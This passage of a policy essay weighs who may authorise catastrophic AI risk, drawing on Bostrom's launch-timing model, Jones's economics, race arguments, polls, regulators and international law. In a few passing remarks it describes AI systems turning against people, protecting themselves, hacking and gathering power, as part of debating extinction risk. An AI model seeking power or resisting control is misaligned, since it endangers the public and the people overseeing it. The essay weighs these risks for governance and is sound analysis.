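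Aaronson was talking about AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against using such a number as a limit for each new model, because the risks would add up. If every release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten releases and 50.7% after 35. With several companies releasing models, 35 releases would not take long.

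However, the releases are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's training methods have a hidden flaw that makes any capable enough model turn against people, and no danger otherwise. If all 35 models are that capable, the total risk is 2% whether companies release one or all of them. Each harmless release would also be evidence that the flaw does not exist.

A limit on the risk of each release can allow more total risk than it appears to, even if all the risks have a common cause. A company assesses a model just before releasing it, when it already knows that the earlier models did no harm. If companies correctly estimate a 2% risk at that point for each of 35 releases, and go ahead every time, the chance that none does harm is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. If the risks have a common cause, a series of safe releases is a good reason to lower the estimate for a minor update,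 but it is weaker evidence about a far more capable model that could do things its predecessors could not. A constant 2% risk over 35 releases is therefore a poor forecast, but a 2% limit on each release would allow it.

A limit on the whole programme would avoid this problem. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. The companies would also have to share a single 2% limit, because five companies that each kept their own total to 2% could together impose a risk of nearly 10%.

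### Surgery on eight billion patients

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

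In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. Even if success added only 20 years, launching it would increase life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

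Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. It follows from his equations that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the risk at which to launch is 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 50% should wait about nine years, and someone who starts with 10% should launch at once. At 19%, another year's work would reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points, but the expected number of lives this saves would about equal the number of people who would die that year and could have been saved by launching earlier.

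The calculation is simplified by assuming a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, the point at which people should stop waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which allow for risk aversion and uneven progress in safety, the best course is often to move fast and then pause for months or a few years once the system exists. He leaves future generations out of the calculation and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

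The simple model also gives the same result whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people certainly die. It would therefore favour a treatment that killed 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person. Few people would accept this implication.

The economist Charles Jones gets lower figures for the highest acceptable risk when the benefits are economic, but similar ones when the benefit is longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) supposes that AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest chance worth accepting depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

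| γ | Faster growth only | Unlimited consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 3, even infinite wealth is not worth a 3% risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and lose everything if they die. Extra years of life do not lose their value this way, so the acceptable risk rises steeply if AI also halves the death rate. Jones warns that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would disagree.

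Both papers make a serious case that a substantial risk could be worth taking, particularly if AI would greatly lengthen lives, but neither argues that a company is entitled to take it. Jones assumes a planner who maximises everybody's welfare, and Bostrom writes as though the world could choose the launch date. The acceptable risk in the table ranges from 1.9% to over 90%, depending largely on how much people value wealth, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of that.

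The surgery comparison counts against the companies, because a surgeon needs consent even for an operation that would raise the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. People therefore disagree about when to launch, but there can be only one launch for everyone. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, pressing ahead for their own good would be extreme paternalism.

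The public also cannot rely on developers to be careful just because they would die too. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Developers may also have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many of them lean towards a form of utilitarianism on which enough happy AIs could make up for the loss of humanity. Its evidence is weak, since it relies on one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction for such reasons. But a much milder difference in values would be enough for developers and the public to disagree about which risks are worth taking.

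### The people who die waiting

Delaying superintelligence to make it safer also harms people who never agreed to wait. About 62 million people die each year. If a successful superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay causes more deaths among people now alive than it prevents, unless it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points.

This is a good reason to take the harm of delay into account. But failing to rescue someone is usually different from endangering someone else. A dying patient has a strong claim to treatment, but not to a treatment that might kill everyone in the hospital. A company that decides not to build a dangerous model violates nobody's rights, even if the model might have saved lives.

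A compulsory pause is harder to defend, because a government would be forcibly stopping people from looking for a cure. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret or military programmes, requiring oppressive enforcement, or turning into a permanent ban. A government that wants to stop AI development therefore also needs the authority to make that decision for people who would rather take the risk. The dying should certainly have a say. Speed may be worth some danger for their sake, but that does not give the companies a right to decide how fast to go.

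### Someone else would build it

In The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic care about the danger of the technology but feel obliged to build it first because they expect their rivals to be reckless. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because the risk does not disappear if one company stops.

Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful developer joins the race and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%, or 400 million fewer expected deaths. But a new competitor may make everyone hurry. If their risks rise to 28% and 14%, the overall risk is 21%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

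DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. As Häggström tells it, OpenAI began partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI began because their founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group joined for a similar reason, and the result was a race between four companies. Häggström accepts that such motives explain what the companies do but denies that they excuse it.

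He may be too harsh on a company that makes the race safer. People may act without permission in an emergency, as a passenger may grab the wheel if a bus driver faints. But the passenger should not drive on for years without looking for another driver, and should hand over the wheel when one arrives. The race argument can therefore justify taking part for now, if the company's presence really lowers the risk. The company then also has a duty to seek outside control, since it says it would rather not be racing.

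More than 1,000 tech employees, including Amodei, called on Washington in July 2026 to support a coordinated slowdown. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls, so a company can evidently pause briefly even during a race.

### Customers and legislators

People can use AI models without accepting the risks of developing them. Suppose a woman finds a chatbot worth $20 a month but would give up $1,000 to see every company stop building more powerful models. If she cancels her subscription, she loses a useful tool and the danger stays almost the same. So it makes sense for her to keep the chatbot, and her payments are evidence only of what she thinks of the product. Other people use AI because their employers require it, and in a survey that Truthdig cites, only 43% of American employees viewed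 AI favourably. Widespread use is good evidence that AI has benefits, and so that some risk may be worth taking, but it does not give the companies permission to endanger anyone, least of all people who have never used their products.

Companies can also point out that innovators do not normally need a vote. Nobody asked the public to approve the telephone, and a society that held a referendum on each invention would have very few inventions. Letting innovators proceed without a vote is sound for most technology because courts and legislatures can deal with the harm later. Where a mistake could kill many people at once, as with reactors and rockets, the law usually requires permission first. Torres asks what would happen if the head of a fertiliser company announced a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely stop the company if they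 believed him.

However, the companies have a better legal argument than Torres allows. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, and New York's legislators chose to drop a ban on unreasonably risky models. It is no longer true that elected politicians have overlooked the danger, which weakens the fourth premise.

Legislators' permission to develop AI does not refute the charge that developers wrong people who never agreed to the risk. No legislature has declared that a one in ten chance of extinction is acceptable. The United States has no federal law that regulates AI models, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. And legislators in New York do not answer to people in India, who would die in the same catastrophe. Still,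 unlike the replies about benefits and delay, the reply about legislators bears on who may decide. It gives companies a reasonable claim to take the ordinary risks that legislators have knowingly left to them, but a poor claim to take one as large as Hubinger describes.

### What if the danger is imaginary?

Many critics of the AI industry do not believe in the danger at all, or think it gets too much attention. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes. The executives' warnings in September came as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. Lennard also raises the suspicion that the warnings are hype to attract investors. That seems unlikely in Hubinger's case, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and, as Lennard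 notes, AI stocks fell during the week of warnings.

Even if Lennard is right that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, this does not help the companies' case. People who live beside a noisy data centre may not have agreed to it either, so the same complaint applies to present harms. Lennard's objection concerns which dangers deserve attention, not whether the risk of catastrophe is worth taking or whether developers may take it.

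In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) attacks the first premise more directly. He calls the claim that software will cause a mass extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and sees no evidence that software is about to gain human awareness. But Coxon warned about systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources, and a system could do that without being aware of anything. Bode accepts that criminals might use AI to make biological weapons or attack a power grid. He thinks the deeper problem is that American regulators no longer work, which is hardly a reason to leave the decision to companies.

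Some doubts about extinction risk are more careful. A standard argument for that risk is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading versions of this argument and notes that if such threats are unlikely, it becomes more attractive to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead. Amodei has written that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain in detail why this particular theory fails.

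On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers the complaint that nobody can conceive of superintelligence. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. The example shows that a strange-sounding threat can be real, though many are not.

If the sceptics are right, the charge largely fails, because there would be no serious risk of catastrophe for anyone to authorise. AI companies would need no more permission than other software companies. Developers who believed the risk was 10% and went ahead would not have endangered humanity, but they would still have shown a disturbing willingness to gamble with other people's lives, as Compton apparently did before the first atomic test. No other reply could show both that the risk is worth taking and that companies may take it.

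Scepticism about the risk is an awkward defence for companies whose leaders have signed a statement about extinction, and it requires a lot of confidence. Someone who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right, but thinks the risk is 10% if they are wrong, should still put the risk at 1%, which means 80 million expected deaths. To get from there to Häggström's 8,000 through scepticism alone, she would have to be 99.999% sure that the sceptics are right, and she would need better grounds than the word of a company that profits from going ahead.

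## Who could authorise catastrophic AI risk?

Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying soon for the prospect of a far longer life. Researchers in Australia put a similar choice to 933 people in 2025, and half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

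By Bostrom's life-expectancy test, those people turned down an excellent offer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, someone with 40 years left could expect 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 years by accepting. But people who refuse may not believe in the extra 20 years, or may care whether their grandchildren will exist at all, which the test doesn't count. With a sample of 933, the true share who would refuse could be a few points above or below half. So the survey shows that Australians are split over a risk less than a tenth the size of Hubinger's, but not that most would refuse it.

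### What polls can and cannot show

Four in five of the Australians surveyed would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even 50-year delays, although many of today's adults would not live to see the benefits. Assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone, the ten-year delay would reduce expected deaths from it by 360 million. But about 620 million people would die of other causes during the delay, and on the most hopeful view superintelligence could have saved them. As Noetel reports it, the question mentioned only the delay and the risk, and support might fall if people were also asked to consider those deaths.

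The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title calls for caution. In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares aviation's risk of death, 1 in 30 million per flight, with forecasters' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the lowest of which is 2%. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000. The ratio would mean little anyway, because the aviation figure covers a single flight and the AI figure covers about 75 years.

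The article doesn't show how it reached 4,000, but the figure fits a comparison of deaths per year. Airliners kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the toll if five large airliners crashed every day, as Noetel asks readers to imagine. Spread across eight billion people, that is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 each, slightly below the 1 in 10,000 that British regulators ordinarily tolerate for people living near a hazardous plant. On these figures, AI exceeds the aviation standard by a factor of thousands but narrowly meets the British limit, because the British limit on individual risk does not depend on whether people die one at a time or all at once.

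Other polls asked different questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Results were more mixed when Roy Morgan, a commercial polling firm that was not campaigning on the issue, polled 3,543 Australians that October. In its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65% held the view in the title, but only 25% thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years.

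These results are consistent with each other if many people would refuse a 5% risk but do not believe that it exists. A question that asks people to assume the risk tests what they value rather than what they expect to happen, and their values are more useful for deciding on a limit.

Polls can also be evidence against a developer's claim that people would agree if asked. It is hard to presume that the public consents to a 10% risk when half of them refuse a 1% risk. But no poll result amounts to permission. The 933 Australians answered for themselves about a hypothetical bargain. Nobody appointed them to speak for anyone else, and they could not set conditions or enforce the deal. Answers also depend on the wording, as they did in Wolfenschiessen when the interviewers mentioned money, so a government that treated polls as permission would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the questions.

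### Who should pick the number?

Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Low trust doesn't prove that the companies would choose badly, and they know their models better than anyone. However, setting a limit requires both estimating the risk and deciding how much is acceptable, and knowledge of the models helps only with the estimate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for extra safeguards. A risk threshold might allow a model to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing a million people by at most 1 in 100,000, which is ten expected deaths a year. Engineers would then work out which abilities could push the risk over that limit, such as guiding a novice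 through growing a virus, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. The operator of the chemical works faced the same temptation, because dividing the estimated danger by five was enough to make the safety valves optional.

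Someone still has to choose the 1 in 100,000 threshold, which means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the threshold. There are good reasons to agree, since a regulator does not profit from a release, gets its powers from a law that elected politicians can repeal, and can hold every company to the same limit.

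In other fields, though, regulators have sometimes set limits with little public input, as the FAA did for rocket launches. Regulators' expertise also only helps them judge whether a model meets a limit, not how many deaths a faster cure for cancer is worth. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators can consult the public when they set thresholds, as the American nuclear regulator did, and they call for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept.

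Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds for advanced AI systems on their own. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and other institutes, reports their responses to 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set the thresholds. Participants wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also expected conflicts of interest, since a company might underestimate a risk to stay below the limit.

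This result is compatible with letting a regulator decide after hearing everyone else, which is roughly how HSE arrived at its figures for British plants. It should not be read as support for a panel that includes companies and requires unanimity, because each company could then block any limit it disliked. The result also deserves somewhat less weight because most of the people invited belonged to an OECD network that advises governments on AI, and people who do that for a living are likely to favour consultation.

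A limit also needs someone who can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the result. If the agency were understaffed, the requirement would do little more than delay releases. The institute adds that there are only about five frontier developers to assess, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) would instead have licensed private assessors judge whether the largest developers do enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so its effect would depend heavily on who defines "acceptable".

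The American government has already shown that it can keep a frontier model from the public, contrary to the common claim that governments are powerless to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that by late July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had gone offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. But export controls govern foreign access to technology, and officials who rely on them don't have to explain how much risk to the public would have been acceptable. After the restrictions on Fable, the legal research institute LawAI argued in comments on a draft federal bill that Congress should address such risks through a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate process. It thought the bill should not pass without changes, including stronger federal powers.

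### Legislatures, citizens' assemblies and referendums

Voters can remove legislators, so a legislature has a better claim than a regulator to decide how much danger the benefits of AI are worth. It could write a risk limit into law, as the Dutch did for hazardous sites, or tell a regulator to propose one and then vote on it.

Such a law is hard to pass in the United States. When the heads of the AI companies asked for regulation in September, neither the president nor Congress was rushing to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that one specialist expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so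 most members of Congress could favour a limit without it becoming law, and the companies would continue to accept the risk.

A citizens' assembly avoids some of the problems of party politics. Organisers draw its members by lot, and the members spend several weekends questioning experts before they make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024. An assembly could consider the Australian survey's questions after hearing Bostrom on the people who would die during a ten-year delay and Häggström on the people who might die without one. Its members could then say what risk they would accept and on what terms.

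But the rest of the public would not have chosen these members and could not dismiss them. The organisers pick the question and the witnesses, so an assembly funded by an AI company would have the same problem as Harvard's advisory committee on the balloon flight. After weeks of studying the evidence, the members are also no longer typical of the public, and someone who did not take part could fairly say that their conclusion is not hers. Their recommendation probably needs a vote by the legislature or the public before it binds anyone, as it did in Ireland.

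A referendum lets everyone answer, but only yes or no, to a question someone else has written. Suppose voters must choose between going ahead at an estimated 5% risk of catastrophe and waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5%. If specialists' estimates of the current risk differ by a factor of a hundred, the result shows only what voters would want if the 5% figure were right. A referendum is therefore better suited to setting a principle, such as the highest risk anyone may impose, than to deciding on a particular AI model that will be out of date within months.

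As with the genetically modified mosquitoes, a bare majority seems too small to authorise something irreversible. It may be enough to authorise a delay, since voters can end the delay at the next vote, though that would be too late for people who died in the meantime.

| | Who can remove the deciders | What they are well placed to decide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Owners and directors | How a model works and what safeguards cost | They profit from going ahead |
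| National regulator | Government or legislature | Whether a model meets a limit | Weak mandate to choose the limit |
| Legislature | Voters | How much risk the benefits are worth | Slow, and often deadlocked |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, but it soon disbands | What informed people would accept | Cannot enforce its conclusions |
| Referendum | Nobody, though voters can vote again | A clear general principle | One crude question at a time |
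| International body | Member governments | A limit that covers every country | Needs the states that host developers |

These candidates could share the work, with an assembly recommending a limit, a legislature adopting it, and a regulator applying it to each model using evidence from the companies. Arrangements like this take years to build, and current proposals differ mainly in what would happen in the meantime.

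### Stop until people agree, or go on until a government objects

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which over 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Experts therefore could not lift the ban by agreeing that superintelligence was safe unless the public also wanted it.

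The statement does not define strong public buy-in. It could mean 60% support in a poll, approval by referendum in the countries where the developers work, or Häggström's solid majority of humanity, and these tests could easily give different answers. Someone would also need the authority to impose the ban. Still, under the statement nobody should build superintelligence while people disagree, and most proposals are less clear about what should happen in the meantime.

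Employees of the frontier developers asked for much less in July 2026. Their letter, which had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz quoted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They say competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found industry leaders moving towards the same view.

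A public cannot refuse a risk if nobody can enforce the refusal. If a government wanted to stop large training runs today, it would need to know where they were taking place and to be able to check that rivals had stopped too. Building the tools to do this would not authorise the risk, but it would let whoever has the authority enforce a refusal.

Amodei went further at the end of November. In September he had asked the industry to slow its progress, mostly through commitments by the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he outlines a law with five elements. According to Stanton, developers would have to:

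- assess the risks whenever they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents
- submit models to government agencies or licensed outside testers
- give outside evaluators in the company roughly the access of an employee
- wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors
- keep to limits on how fast the whole industry's models improve

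The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would then no longer make several of their current decisions alone. Amodei also argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company can endanger the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

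The length of the wait can determine whether there is time to act on an outside review. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report came out 67 days after the report. A 60-day wait starting with the report would have ended a week before the review came out, while a 90-day wait would have left about three weeks to act on it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

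David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but the makers of small custom models cannot. A $10 million audit would hardly matter to a company that spends $10 billion a year, but it would bankrupt a start-up that has raised $5 million. This is a strong objection to applying the same rules to every developer. It is much weaker against rules for frontier models only, since a start-up that cannot afford the audit cannot afford to train such a model either. However, VandeHei and Allen say that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Exempting those models would protect start-ups but would not address that danger.

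In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different charge of capture, against Amodei's September essay. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already follows the practices he wants to impose on everyone. Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside Anthropic would not stay independent. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, does much the same work as the staff and earns a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Evaluators would not be independent either if Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn.

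The November plan addresses part of this, because the law would make the evaluators compulsory and give the government the final decision. The question of pay remains, but an AI regulator could handle it as the American nuclear regulator does, by charging the companies it licenses and employing its own inspectors. The test of regulatory capture should be who writes the limit and who can tighten it. Amodei's plan would pass if officials defined "unacceptable risk" after a public process, but not if they copied the definition from Anthropic's own policy.

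Mowshowitz also doubts the plan because he considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate", whereas Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, auditors who confirm that a company followed its procedures will not make anyone safer. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would still be making that judgement itself.

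Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and doesn't want to lose the benefits. Under his plan, development continues unless a government objects, while under the Statement on Superintelligence it stops until the public agrees. The two approaches might have similar results if the government works and the process is fair. But if Congress is deadlocked, development would continue under his plan and remain stopped under the Statement. Since the developers themselves describe the danger as grave, it seems reasonable that they should need approval, at least for systems far beyond today's. However, that argument depends on how strong the evidence of danger is, and a ban in one country would not bind the others.

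### The other 96%

In November 2026, local ballots in the United States let voters refuse a data centre, a large building of computers on which companies train and run AI models, but not the models themselves. A town that votes no avoids the noise and the demand for electricity, but the company can train the same model in another county. A town that refuses nuclear waste at least avoids having the waste, whereas people who vote against a data centre could still be killed in a global catastrophe caused by the model.

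Countries are in the same position as the town. If Australia banned the training of frontier models, the risk to Australians would hardly change, because the leading developers work in the United States and China. Even if the US Congress knowingly accepted a 1% risk of extinction after thorough debate, about 77 million of the 80 million expected deaths would be outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

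Foreigners would get some protection from American caution. Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so a limit strict enough for worried Americans would protect Indians equally well. But Americans would gain more of the profits, tax revenue and military advantage, so they might accept a higher risk than Indians would.

International law offers a partial answer. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged farms in Washington state. A tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let people on its territory cause serious injury of this kind in another country. The International Court of Justice has since recognised a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on hazardous activities, including those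 with a low probability of disastrous harm. Under these articles, the state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation, have the danger assessed, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed.

Applied to AI, the argument is that the United States knows about the danger, because the heads of the companies have described it in public, and can control those companies, as the export restrictions showed. It therefore owes other countries the precautions a careful government would take, and a careful government would not leave the decision to the developers. The same would apply to China. This is a good argument for licensing, and it does not require a world government.

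However, the duty requires states only to take care, not to get permission. If consultation fails, the articles let the state go ahead provided that it takes the others' interests into account, so India would have roughly the rights of a resident who objects to a chemical works. The articles are not a binding treaty, and they cover harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Fumes from a smelter fit that description better than a virus that a terrorist designs with a model's help, because the terrorist's crime comes between the developer's activity and the harm. The court can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. The Trail tribunal could look at damaged crops and order Canada to pay, but after human extinction there would be no claimant. Beforehand, a government can always say that the danger is speculative, as American judges did about the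 collider.

That leaves a treaty or an international body. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea on the day Amodei's plan appeared, according to VandeHei and Allen. Few governments would disagree with the principle, but it doesn't set how large a chance of losing control they may accept. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each one. The important question is again who would judge the proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

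An international body would also have to decide how to count votes. One vote for each state would give Iceland as much say as India, while votes by population would let a handful of large countries decide for everyone. If the body adopted the UN Security Council's voting rules, the United States and China could each veto any limit on their own developers. Many governments would also vote on behalf of people who never elected them.

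It is easier to find someone entitled to stop the risk than someone entitled to accept it. A state can ban a dangerous activity at home without any foreigner's permission, so the American and Chinese governments could together stop most of the risk. But their countries have little more than a fifth of the world's population, so if the two governments agreed to go ahead, nearly four-fifths of the people at risk would have had no representation in the decision.
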